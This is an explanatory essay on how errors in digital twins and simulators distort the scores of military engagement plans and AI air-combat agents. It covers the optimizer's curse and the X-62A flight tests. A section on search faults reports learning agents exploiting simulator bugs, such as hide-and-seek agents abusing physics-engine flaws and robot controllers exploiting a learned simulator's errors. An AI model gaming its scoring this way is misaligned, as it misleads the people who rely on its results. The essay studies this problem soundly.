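Comparing a model with a flight is informative only if both involve the same situation. Testers need to give the model the drone's actual route, the wind measured that day and the software version on board, then compare its output with the same quantity recorded in flight. They also need flights that were not used to tune the model, because engineers can adjust a flexible enough model to reproduce almost any ten flights.

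A digital twin must also model the quantities relevant to the question being tested. Banerjee, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Twin: A Quick Overview*, warn that no single kind of twin suits every purpose. Reproducing the drone's flight path, for example, is only part of predicting whether an engagement will succeed.

A simulation can match the real success rate and still mislead, because its errors can cancel out. If the simulated drone's camera sees too far and the simulated opponent reacts too quickly, the first error raises the success rate and the second lowers it, so the rate may be about right over open ground. In hilly country, where the terrain blocks long views, the camera error has little effect and the simulation becomes too pessimistic. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues, 2025),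 a study of small civilian drones, therefore favours field tests that check intermediate values as well as the outcome.

Agreement under tested conditions also does not guarantee agreement under untested ones. Suppose a model matches a drone's flights in winds up to 8 metres per second, but at 12 metres per second the drone's motors reach full power and it can no longer hold its course. The flights in lighter winds would not reveal that limit, so a model that omitted it would still match them. Testers cannot fly every combination of conditions, since five levels each of wind, temperature, altitude, load and radio interference already make 3,125.

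Banerjee and colleagues want validation to produce numerical estimates of model error that support careful extrapolation beyond the conditions testers have checked. This is reasonable, but any such estimate relies on the error changing about as smoothly outside the tested range as inside it, and the motor limit violates that assumption. They also expect testing to depend more on digital models because cost, safety, secrecy and ethics will often rule out comprehensive live tests. Those same obstacles deprive testers of the data they would need to validate the models.

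DARPA's CyPhER Forge programme aims to get more validation out of each test flight. DARPA complains that test teams still spend their time "spot-checking" detailed models at thousands of separate hand-flown conditions and use less than 5 percent of the data they collect. In the programme, flight data would update a twin of the aircraft in real time, each prediction would include a measure of its uncertainty, and software would choose the next safe manoeuvre expected to add the most information to the model. The goal is to cut test points by a factor of ten. DARPA planned to begin work in the last quarter of 2026, so it is too early for results. The twin would cover areas such as aerodynamics, structures and propulsion, on which an instrumented aircraft can supply data.

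### Where the errors come from

The simplest errors are wrong numbers in a correct equation. For example, a digital twin might use a battery's original capacity after 200 flights have worn it down to 88 percent of that. Live data from the drone correct this kind of error very well.

Errors in the physics are harder to fix because the equations are missing something. *Multi-Fidelity Digital Twins* (Arrieta, 2021) describes a car model that calculates engine torque with a simple formula that leaves out engine temperature. This is a sensible shortcut for testing whether the car stays in its lane. But if the real engine loses power on a long climb in hot weather, adjusting the numbers in the formula will not reproduce the loss across all conditions.

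Russell Bernal and colleagues, most of them at the University of Notre Dame, built a terrain model from US Geological Survey elevation data and satellite images so that a drone could work out the coordinates of a person in its camera picture. The software draws a line from the camera through the person and finds where it meets the modelled ground. In a software-only test, its coordinates were off by far less than a millimetre. In the field, when the drones calculated the position of the point at the centre of the picture, the horizontal error averaged about 1.5 metres and reached 4.2 metres.

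Sensors accounted for much of the difference. The terrain model put the ground at a flat test site 274 to 275 metres above sea level. On a single day, one drone sitting on that ground reported its altitude as 280 metres in one test, and as 270 and then 272 metres in another. A simulated drone with a perfect altimeter would not have had these errors.

Terrain data also have gaps. The elevation data cover only bare earth, so the team had to add trees and buildings from satellite images. The elevation points are 1 to 10 metres apart, depending on the place, and a narrow ridge or gully can fall between them. Weather models also miss local detail, because a forecast with one wind speed for a whole valley leaves out the turbulence behind a ridge.

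Laboratory tests missed a communications failure. In one test, a drone detected a person and sent the coordinates to a second drone, and both turned to face the person. This worked repeatedly in hardware-in-the-loop tests with simulated drones. At the farm, message delays were different and some messages got lost, so the team had to change the code that received messages.

The largest errors arose when parts of the system interacted. The terrain model returned the right point on the ground for a given line of sight. But the drone calculated that line from a faulty altitude estimate, so the person's coordinates came out too near or too far. During tests in a gully with poor satellite positioning, the errors exceeded 10 metres, and the drone kept flying left of its intended path and almost hit some trees. A test of the terrain model alone would not have found these errors.

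Russell Bernal and colleagues used two drones of the same type on one task, in a hilly region without mountains, with nobody trying to interfere. The sizes of these errors are therefore weak evidence about any particular weapon, though most systems that combine a map, a position sensor and a radio are likely to have the same kinds of error.

The opponent model is probably the weakest part of most combat simulations. DARPA's *AIR* page, on its programme for AI in long-range air combat, lists deception and uncertain knowledge of the adversary among the "previously avoided" research problems. In the Zhengzhou experiments, changing the simulated opponent moved one set of plans' success rate by more than 60 points, far more than sampling error could explain. Real enemies also change their behaviour once they have seen a tactic, and a model built from earlier observations will not include that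 change.

A simulation can also produce an accurate result for the wrong plan. In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, Ko and Lin (2026) had a language model turn an operator's requests into simulated changes to automated lines that sort surgical instruments. In one case the software mistranslated a rule about priorities and the faulty version was simulated, so the result described a task the operator had not requested. Ko and Lin's checks caught seven of eight invalid inputs, but they had not compared their digital twin with independent physical measurements, so the checks could confirm that a plan worked in the twin but not that the twin was accurate.

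### How errors multiply along a chain

Most engagement plans need several things to go right in sequence. The drone has to reach the area, keep its radio link, find the target and identify it correctly, and then the weapon has to work. If each of these five links has a 95 percent chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

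If a plan has five independent links that must all work, and each works 90 percent of the time, the plan succeeds 59 percent of the time. A simulation that puts each link at 95 percent would predict 77 percent, so a 5-point error in each link overstates the plan's success rate by 18 points. Few validation tests could reliably detect a 5-point error in one link. For the plan to succeed 90 percent of the time, each link would need to work about 98 percent of the time.

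Analysts often measure each link's success rate separately, rather than given that the earlier links succeeded, and multiply the results. This is correct only if the links fail independently, and jamming can make their failures related. It can disrupt navigation and radio communication at once, and can leave the drone searching for its target in the wrong place.

Suppose jamming occurs on one mission in five. Without jamming, each of the five links works 98 percent of the time, and with jamming each works 58 percent of the time. Averaged over all missions, each link works 90 percent of the time, just as in the second calculation above. But the results for the whole plan are quite different:

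| Situation | Chance that all five links work |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the 90 percent averages as if independent | 59% |
| Missions without jamming | 90% |
| Missions with jamming | 7% |
| All missions together | 74% |

Here the assumption of independence makes the plan look worse than it is. Failures cluster in the jammed missions, so more missions succeed overall than independence would predict. The 74 percent is still a poor guide for a commander, because the chance of success on any given day is 90 percent without jamming and 7 percent with it. If the simulation contains no jamming, it will produce a success rate of about 90 percent, with an interval of plus or minus 0.6 percentage points after 10,000 runs.

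When a plan includes backups, the error reverses, and assuming independence overstates the chance of success. Suppose the plan sends three such drones and needs only one to succeed. If each had an independent 74 percent chance, the chance that at least one gets through would be 98 percent. But all three face the same jamming. Counting jammed and unjammed missions separately lowers the figure to 84 percent, so the risk of total failure is about nine times what the independent calculation gives. A fourth or fifth drone adds little, because the plan nearly always works already without jamming, and under jamming each extra drone has only a 7 percent chance.

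Running the whole plan in one simulation avoids multiplying separate success rates, provided that the simulated jamming acts on every affected link at once. If the radio and navigation models each draw their own random failures, the result rests on the same false assumption as multiplication, that the failures are independent, and the error is harder to spot.

### Trading detail for speed

Detailed simulations are slow, which limits how many runs anyone can do. Arrieta simulated 52 seconds of driving with a detailed model of the car's radar, which took 239 seconds. When he replaced the radar model with a simple rule that read the other vehicle's position directly from the simulation, the run took 23 seconds and the car's movements were almost the same.

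On one computer, 10,000 runs would take about four weeks with the detailed model and under three days with the simple one. In an hour, the detailed model could complete 15 runs and the simple one about 155. At a success rate near 90 percent, the extra runs would reduce the sampling error from roughly 15 percentage points to 5. The simple model is less realistic, however, because its simulated car has a radar that never misses anything. The two models agreed in a scenario with one other vehicle, but they might not in heavy rain or dense traffic.

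Multi-fidelity simulation combines models with different levels of detail. In one common approach, analysts run a fast model thousands of times and a detailed model a few hundred times, then use the detailed runs to correct the fast ones. Suppose the fast model gives a success rate of 90 percent over 10,000 runs. The analysts then run both models on the same 200 situations, and the detailed model succeeds in 12 fewer of them. That is a difference of 6 percentage points, so they lower the estimate to 84 percent. With only 200 pairs, the correction is itself uncertain, perhaps by 4 points either way. The 84 percent is also only an estimate of what the detailed model would have given over 10,000 runs, so if that model misrepresents the opponent, the corrected figure carries the same error.

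Another way to gain speed is a surrogate model, a learned approximation of a slow simulator. Engineers run the slow simulator on thousands of situations and train a machine-learning model to predict the result from the situation. They test the model on simulator runs kept out of training. The surrogate can then make a prediction in a fraction of a second. It may predict the behavior of one component, such as a radar, or the outcome of a whole battle.

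A surrogate trained to copy a slower simulator adds its own error to the simulator's. It also tends to fail without warning on situations unlike those in its training data, and a planning program searching for unusual plans will keep producing such situations. Rerunning the best-scoring plans in the slow simulator before showing them to anyone helps, but it catches only the surrogate's errors.

Arrieta also cites a study of driver-assistance systems in which the same digital twin gave different results for the same test in two simulators. Running a plan in a second simulator is therefore an easy check. If the results differ, at least one simulator is wrong. Matching results are less conclusive, because both simulators may rely on the same mistaken intelligence estimate of the enemy.

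### Learned models of air combat

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, or AIR, is one of the largest public efforts to build such models for combat. It aims to develop software that can fly groups of fighters in battles beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors. DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI ‘reinforcements’ to bolster US air combat capability* reported a four-year plan with $30 million for the first phase and $40 million for the second. The programme has two technical areas, which are building fast, accurate models that represent uncertainty and improve automatically as more data arrive, and developing AI agents that learn to fight in them.

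Lockheed Martin (2024) received $4.6 million to build surrogate models of aircraft, sensors, electronic warfare and weapons. It said the programme would make the government's existing models faster and bring their predictions closer to real performance. BAE Systems (2024) received $4 million for similar work on sensors, electronic warfare and weapons. Both announcements predate the work, and neither gives a figure for how far the existing models' predictions were from real performance.

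The agents have since begun to fly. Aerospace America reports that they trained through thousands of hours of simulation, and that live tests would start with dogfights and build up to two aircraft against two. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had controlled a modified F-16 in flight and said the programme would keep working on the "speed and predictivity" of its models. The outgoing programme manager said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern warfare and how far anyone could trust it there.

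A study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory supports the same programme. In *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, Li and Castor (2026) tested whether machine learning could predict the outcome of simulated two-against-two air battles between aircraft flown by autonomous agents. They trained four types of model on 53 features of each run, including the distance between aircraft, altitude, speed and the number of missiles available. They also looked at whether the models could predict tactical errors and unfamiliar game plans.

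XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, performed best overall. It classified 91.7 percent of outcomes correctly, and its R² (the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for) was 0.712 out of a possible 1. Seven minutes into a run, it predicted the winner correctly 84.7 percent of the time. A long short-term memory network, which is designed for data that unfold over time, did best early on, predicting the winner with 87.8 percent accuracy after one minute.

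Those are good scores for a fast predictor, though how good depends on how lopsided the battles were. If one side won 85 percent of the runs, a rule that always named that side would score 85 percent. An analyst could use the predictor to stop hopeless runs early or to find when a battle turned. But even the early predictions used data from the battle's opening minutes, which a planner does not have before takeoff.

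In an earlier study, *Engagement Decision Support*, Dantas and colleagues (2021) trained an XGBoost model on simulated air battles to predict an index of mission success, which was meant to help pilots decide whether to engage. The model reached an R² of nearly 0.8. This is higher than Li and Castor's figure, but the two studies predicted different things from different simulated battles, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better.

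DARPA has also sought fast models that would serve commanders directly. Its DISCORD programme would use simplified physics models, live sensor data and detailed simulation to generate varied tactical options, according to a notice on FedOps, a site that lists federal contract opportunities. The notice says commanders should be able to validate the results. They could perhaps judge whether an option makes tactical sense, but they would have no practical way to tell whether the simplified physics had distorted its score.

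Both prediction studies measured agreement with simulated battles, which only loosely limits how well the predictions would agree with real ones. Suppose a predictor predicts the same winner as the simulator in 91.7 percent of battles, and the simulator predicts the real winner in 80 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the predictor differs from the simulator only in battles the simulator gets right, it predicts the real winner in about 72 percent of cases. If it differs only in battles the simulator gets wrong, it predicts the real winner in about 88 percent. Results from real engagements would be needed to determine where the two differ and to measure the simulator's accuracy.

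## Why does the top-ranked plan tend to be overrated?

Any single plan's score may be too high or too low, but the top score in a long list is usually too high, because plans reach the top partly by being good and partly because the simulator's errors raise their scores.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that even if a simulator's estimates are all right on average, a person who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to do worse than estimated.

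*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The top-ranked plan scores at least as high as the best plan, meaning the one with the highest true success rate, but its true rate is no higher than the best plan's. Score minus true rate is therefore at least as large for the top-ranked plan as for the best plan. With unbiased estimates, this difference averages zero for the best plan, so it averages zero or more for the top-ranked plan.

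### A thousand plans

Suppose software generates a thousand plans that all have a true success rate of 60 percent. The simulator's errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, average zero, and are independent from plan to plan. Their standard deviation, a measure of typical size, is 5 percentage points. About two-thirds of the plans will score between 55 and 65 percent. But the highest of a thousand independent normal values lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so

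top score ≈ 60 + 3.24 × 5 ≈ 76 percent

The top plan on the commander's list is rated 76 percent and the bottom one 44 percent, even though the two are equally good.

Real plans differ in quality, so suppose their true success rates also vary normally around 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The scores now have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.07 points, and the top score averages 60 + 3.24 × 7.07 ≈ 83 percent. Real differences and errors contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of the top plan's 23-point lead over the mean is real, and its true success rate is about 71 percent.

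Picking the top-ranked plan is still sensible. A plan chosen at random would succeed 60 percent of the time, and even the best of the thousand plans would succeed only about 76 percent of the time. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse is in the overoptimistic estimate and doesn't necessarily make the decision a bad one. The harm comes from relying on the 83 percent estimate. For example, a commander who requires an 80 percent chance of success before attacking would approve this plan, even though its true chance is lower than that.

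The overstatement grows slowly with the number of options. For options of equal true value, Smith and Winkler put the average overstatement at 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options and 1.54 with ten. If that standard deviation is 5 points, the top-ranked plan is overrated by about 4 points on average with three plans, 8 with ten, 16 with a thousand and 24 with a million.

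The effect weakens when some options are clearly better than others. In an example with three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73 percent of the time, and the chosen option falls short of its estimated value by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation.

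The result of the thousand-plan example depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the simulator adds the same 10 points to every plan's score, the ranking stays the same and choosing the top plan adds no further error. But the top plan's score is still 10 points too high, and comparing the plans will not reveal this. Real errors are probably partly common to all plans and partly specific to each. If three-quarters of the error variance is common, the specific part has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Selecting the top-scoring plan from a thousand equally good ones then overstates its score by about 8 points, in addition to any common error.

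The top-ranked plan is also overrated less when many of the plans are near-copies. If the thousand plans are 50 small variations on each of 20 ideas, and variations on one idea share the same error, the simulator makes only 20 independent errors, and the top score is about 9 points too high.

More runs reduce only the part of the overstatement that comes from sampling error. If that were the only error, 10,000 runs per plan would leave the top-ranked of a thousand equally good plans overrated by less than 2 points. If the 5-point error comes from model error that differs between plans, the overstatement stays at 16 points regardless of the number of runs.

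### When the search finds a fault

The thousand plans in the example benefit from errors by luck. A search program or a learning system can benefit from them systematically, because it tries a plan, receives a score, and adjusts later plans to favour whatever raised the score. If a fault in the simulator raised the score, the program favours plans that benefit from that fault.

Suppose one possible plan in 10,000 triggers a fault that makes it score 100 percent when its true success rate is 20 percent. The fault raises the average score across all possible plans by only 0.008 percentage points, so a validation test on typical plans would almost certainly miss it. A random batch of a thousand plans would include such a plan about one time in ten. A search that can follow rising scores towards the fault may find such a plan nearly every time and rank it first, overrated by 80 points. Calculations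 of the optimizer's curse would not predict an error that large, because they are based on the typical size of the errors.

Learning systems have exploited flaws in simulators for years. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from AI researchers, most of them previously undocumented firsthand accounts. In one, software agents learning to play a simulated game of hide-and-seek repeatedly exploited bugs in the physics engine, the part of the simulator that works out how objects move and collide. Dharna and colleagues argue that modern foundation models, trained on internet-scale data, have not solved the problem and can make it worse. Because the collection is curated, it shows that exploitation happens in many kinds of system but not how often.

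In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking controllers inside learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict a four-legged robot's next state from its recent states and commands. Singh then ran the controllers in a separate physics model. In one comparison, they fell in all 80 episodes in the physics model, but in at most 0.2 percent of the episodes that the learned simulator generated. The controllers had learned movements that the simulator's errors made look better than they were.

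More accurate prediction did not reliably prevent this. Singh made 18 copies of a published simulator and trained them further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted better than the original over one and eight time steps, yet 13 produced controllers that failed. Singh used no real robot and built the physics model by hand, so the numbers may not carry over to other machines. Still, the results show that a simulator's average accuracy is weak protection when optimization leads to the cases where it is least accurate.

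Conventional physics engines have faults too. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a tool that finds false collisions, which an engine reports when the simulated objects are not touching, and measures how much they change robots' benchmark scores.

One response is to improve the simulator in the situations that the optimizer's plans lead to. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that must cross a space through a small gap in a wall, where the wind is complicated. The simulator is first trained on data from random movement. The algorithm detects that the simulator is inaccurate in the gap and concentrates later training there until its predictions are accurate. This works if engineers can collect new data wherever the simulator is inaccurate. They can often do that for their own drone's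 motors, but not for an enemy's air defences.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior estimate, such as the average for plans of that kind. With normal errors, the adjusted score is

adjusted score = average + (true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)) × (score − average)

In the example where plans differ in quality, both variances are 25, so the fraction is one half. The winner's score falls from 83 percent to about 71, which is right on average.

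Shrinking the scores can change the plans' order only if the simulator's error variance is larger for some plans than for others. Suppose a familiar type of plan scores 75 percent with a typical error of 2 points, and an unusual one scores 80 percent with a typical error of 8. With the same average and true spread as before, the familiar plan's score shrinks to 73 percent and the unusual plan's to 66, which reverses their order.

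Ben-Haim asks where the prior probabilities are supposed to come from. The spread of scores gives the total variance, but not how much of it is error. Analysts can calculate the sampling error from the number of runs, but if they treat that as the whole error after 10,000 runs per plan, the formula will barely change the 83 percent. Shrinking the scores towards their average also can't remove a bias common to all the plans, because the average has the same bias.

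The method can work well where real outcomes are available. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their version reduced bias and gave more reliable intervals than existing methods in evaluations at Meta, even when some of its assumptions were substantially wrong. Military planners have far fewer real outcomes for estimating the error variance.

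### Trying the finalists in a second simulator

Another approach is to rescore the winner in a simulator that was not used to choose it. If the second simulator's errors are unbiased and independent of the first's, its score for the plan that first scored 83 percent will average 71 percent. Rerunning the plan in the original simulator with new random seeds would remove only the part of the overstatement that came from sampling.

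Selecting a plan by its score in a second simulator reintroduces the bias. If planners rescore the top 20 plans and choose the one with the highest second score, that score will be about 7 or 8 points too high on average, assuming 5-point errors in both simulators. They would need a third source of evidence to get an unbiased estimate.

Simulators can give very different results even for simple situations. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scene was a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position to find dangerous situations. The researchers ran the search 40 times in each simulator and obtained 400 scenarios from each, all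 collisions or near misses.

The system failed to detect the pedestrian in similar numbers of scenarios in the two simulators, 229 in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. But when the researchers ran each simulator's scenarios in the other, only 78 of the 229 PreScan failures recurred in Pro-SiVIC, and in 106 of the 229 the car and pedestrian no longer came close to colliding. Of the 236 Pro-SiVIC failures, 212 recurred in PreScan. The only condition that consistently went with failure in both simulators was a car speed of 72 km/h or more.

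This search looked for failures, while a planner looks for successes, but in both cases the program tends to select scenarios whose results its own simulator exaggerates. That may explain some of the drop from 229 to 78, but not all of it, because most of Pro-SiVIC's failures carried over and the simulators also model sensors and movement differently. The study did not test a real car, so it does not show which simulator was more accurate. Borg and colleagues conclude that a result that fails to carry over to another simulator is unlikely to carry over to the road.

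Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested whether combining simulators improves predictions. They used two general-purpose driving simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, as "digital siblings" to predict when lane-keeping software would drive off the road in a digital twin of a one-sixteenth-scale electric car. A search program generated 10,260 test roads, which the researchers grouped by number of turns and sharpness of curve. For each group, they combined the two simulators' failure rates by multiplying them.

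The study covered three lane-keeping networks, each trained on two kinds of image, which made six cases. In four of them, the two simulators' combined failure rate correlated better with the digital twin's than either simulator's rate did alone. The combination also best predicted which groups would contain failures in four cases, though not the same four. The gains were mostly small. Among the cases where the correlation improved, the highest combined value was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the better simulator alone. In another case, the combination correlated less well than either simulator alone. The clearest benefit of combining them was that testers avoided unknowingly relying on the worse simulator. The twin used as the reference was itself a simulation, although earlier work had found that the software steered it much as it steered the physical car.

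Multiplying the failure rates from two simulators would be a dangerous rule for approving engagement plans, because a plan that fails in 40 percent of runs in one simulator and never in the other would have a combined failure rate of zero. Biagiola and colleagues chose the rule so that testers with little time would concentrate on failures found in both simulators. A commander would want to know about a failure in either one, so the lower of the two success rates is a safer basis for approval.

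### When two simulators share an error

Two simulators can come from different companies and still use the same estimate of a radar's range, the same terrain data or the same few flight tests. If the range estimate is too low, both will overrate every plan that passes just outside the estimated range. A search in the first simulator will favour those plans, and the second will appear to confirm their high ratings.

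Suppose half of the first simulator's error variance comes from mistakes that the second simulator also makes about the same plans. The winner scores 83 percent in the first and about 77 in the second, while its true rate is still about 71. The second score removes only half of the overstatement, and a reader could easily mistake the 6-point difference for agreement between the simulators.

Using separate data for the second model does not necessarily solve this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines programmes that use a model to assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. The researchers created artificial data in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method, which uses a model both to choose assignments and to estimate their benefit, still produced estimated employment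 gains of about 60 percent. Published estimates for such programmes range from 22 to 75 percent.

Some researchers split their data in two, choose with a model trained on one half and evaluate with a model trained on the other. Bastani and colleagues show that this can still produce large false gains, even if the models are accurate on held-out data. Machine-learning methods smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise. The resulting bias may be small for ordinary cases but large for the unusual choices that an optimizer tends to select, and two models trained in the same way can be biased in the same direction. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that optimized decisions with a model and reported the improvement, 53 used evaluation methods vulnerable to this problem, and 35 of those used the same model to choose and to evaluate. Planning software also uses one model for both when it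 ranks plans by simulated success and then reports the winner's score from the same simulation.

Disagreement between models is still a useful warning sign. The robot simulator that Singh audited makes five predictions at once, using networks that share most of their structure. Errors tended to be larger where the five predictions disagreed more, but the disagreement badly understated the size of the errors. Outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a well-calibrated estimate.

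### Choosing plans that tolerate error

Planners can also look for a plan that works under many assumptions instead of the one that scores highest under a single set. They might run each plan against several simulated opponents, with and without jamming, and rank the plans by their worst result. This would have mattered in the Zhengzhou experiments, where a different plan came first against each of three opponents. But worst-case ranking gives a lot of influence to whoever chooses the cases, because one implausibly strong opponent can determine the whole ranking.

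Ben-Haim describes an alternative that starts from the lowest acceptable result. The planner chooses the plan whose score could be most wrong before its true success rate fell below that minimum:

tolerance = (score − minimum) ÷ typical error

Suppose plan A scores 83 percent with a typical error of 12 points, and plan B scores 76 percent with a typical error of 4. If the commander needs at least 65 percent, A's score exceeds that by 1.5 times its typical error and B's by 2.75 times, so B is preferable. If she needs 80 percent, only A's score is high enough, and it exceeds the requirement by only 3 points.

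The planner still needs a source for the typical errors, and it can vary only the assumptions that somebody thought to list. Selection also affects robustness scores. The best worst-case result among thousands of plans is probably partly due to luck, so that plan's true worst case is likely to be worse than the test showed.

### Saving live trials for the finalists

A live trial avoids the simulator's errors, and if planners choose the plan before the trial, selection does not inflate the resulting estimate. Since live trials are scarce, it makes sense to discard weak plans in simulation and test only the remaining ones live.

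A few flights will not reveal a moderate overstatement, since reliably telling a true success rate of 83 percent from one of 71 percent would take around 70 trials. They are much better at catching the large errors that come from exploited faults. A plan that scores 100 percent in simulation but works 20 percent of the time in reality would almost certainly fail at least once in the first three flights.

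Comparing finalists by their live results also reintroduces the optimizer's curse. If five plans each have a true success rate of 70 percent and each gets ten trials, the best of the five will succeed in an average of 8.6 trials. Testers need to fly the chosen plan more times to estimate its true success rate, but they can do this only during development, and only for types of plan.

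## What changed when simulated behaviour was flown?

One of the fullest public records of AI software moving from simulation into live flight comes from the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Pilots on board can take control back from the software. The AI agents that flew it reacted to the situation from moment to moment rather than following plans from a ranked list. But the flights tested an assumption behind a plan's simulated score, that the aircraft and its software will behave in the air as they did in the simulator.

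### Five wins in a simulator

In 2019 DARPA chose eight teams to build agents for simulated one-on-one dogfights, as a first step towards its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest on an open-source flight model. In August 2020 an agent from Heron Systems won the final, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual reality headset. The agent won all five engagements, mostly with fast, accurate gun attacks as the two aircraft first met.

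If the five trials were independent, winning all of them supports a true win rate of at least 55 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That estimate applies only to that pilot in that simulator. The trials may not have been independent, because the pilot may have been adapting. He lasted longest in the fifth engagement, when he manoeuvred sharply out of the plane of the fight.

The agent had perfect information about its opponent's position and movement, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Early simulations also had no rule against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An agent trained without such a rule can learn turns that would damage a real jet. The team added structural limits before live flights, so win rates from before that change are weak evidence of how an agent would perform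 within those limits.

### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

ACE skipped a planned stage of flying the agents on small drones and went straight to an F-16, which saved a year or more but removed an intermediate check. AFRL, the Air Force Research Laboratory, counted 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022, shared between ACE and the laboratory's own air combat programme. The real jet used simulated weapons against simulated opponents.

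DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said differences were to be expected when moving from virtual to live flight. The announcement does not describe the differences or give their size.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, which is encouraging evidence about safety but does not show how well the agents fought. Defense One's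 *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials withheld the win-loss record for "national security reasons".

The agents still did not have to find their opponent. The War Zone's *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies* explains that pods on both jets created a data link through which the F-16 reported its position and movement. A real enemy would not transmit this information. Hefron pointed out that the F-16's data contained noise, unlike the clean data in a simulator. Delays can matter too, because jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour get 176 feet nearer in a tenth of a second. Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School, described "many differences" between simulation and flight, even with the data link.

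Crews could switch between versions of an agent during a flight, which allows a good comparison because both versions fly the same jet on the same day in much the same weather. The official accounts contain no results from such comparisons, which would show whether the version that scored higher in simulation also flew better.

### What 100,000 changed lines show

Kohler also reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Defense One dates those flights from December 2022 to September 2023, which would include at least some of the dogfights, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says all 21 took place before the dogfights.

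The number of changed lines is not a reliable measure of how wrong the simulator was, because the Air Force does not explain why the team made the changes. Some may have corrected faults that only appeared in flight. Others may have added safety limits, connected equipment or prepared the jet to meet a crewed opponent, which the team would have needed to do even with a perfect simulator.

A serious simulator error may also need very few changes to fix, and correcting drag that is wrong by a fifth might take one line of code. Retraining a neural network changes its numerical weights, which a count of code lines may leave out. A log of what the simulator predicted for each flight, what the instruments measured and what the engineers then changed would be much more informative than a line count.

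The software changed during the programme, so a good result from an early flight supports the final version only if later changes left the relevant behaviour intact. Valpiani said engineers could upload changes while the jet waited to take off, which leaves little time to repeat earlier tests.

### An agent that closed too fast

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025) gives the most specific public example of a mismatch between simulation and flight. The company, which developed one of the agents, says its agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day. Before live flight, it expected an agent to kill its opponent in more than 90 percent of offensive matches and to be killed in fewer than 10 percent of defensive ones. The agents also had to pass hardware-in-the-loop tests.

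According to the company, simulation and flight still did not match exactly. In early flights, the pilots found that the agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training.

If the agent had met the company's standards before those flights, its kill rate was above 90 percent and the problem still went undetected. The simulator may have been inaccurate, for example by making it too easy to aim during a fast approach. Or the simulator may have been accurate, and the training may have given the agent too little reason to approach steadily. Shield AI does not say which. If the simulator was wrong and the team only added a rule for closing speed, the simulator's error would remain and could affect other manoeuvres.

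Shield AI says the new rule immediately improved precision and safety, but it gives no before-and-after figures and no live kill rate to compare with the 90 percent standard. Its admission of the flaw is more credible than its claim about the fix, because a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product.

The live dogfights also differed from combat because safety rules required the jets to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet apart. These limits probably restricted the close head-on gun attacks that had worked so well in AlphaDogfight. Even a full set of live results would therefore show only how the agents fought under training rules.

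### Evading a simulated missile

Lockheed Martin reported a much better match between simulation and flight. *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" for the company's missile-evading agent, based on more than 100 test points (planned manoeuvres or conditions) on the X-62A. The project, Have Remy, paired Lockheed Martin engineers with students at the Test Pilot School.

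According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin made dozens of agents and trained them in simplified missile scenarios with randomly varied conditions. This technique, called domain randomization, is meant to produce behaviour that does not depend on one exact model of the aircraft. If engineers vary the simulated engine's response, for example, the agent has to learn manoeuvres that work whether the engine responds slowly or quickly. The agent should then have no special difficulty with the real jet, provided the jet's behaviour falls within the range the engineers chose.

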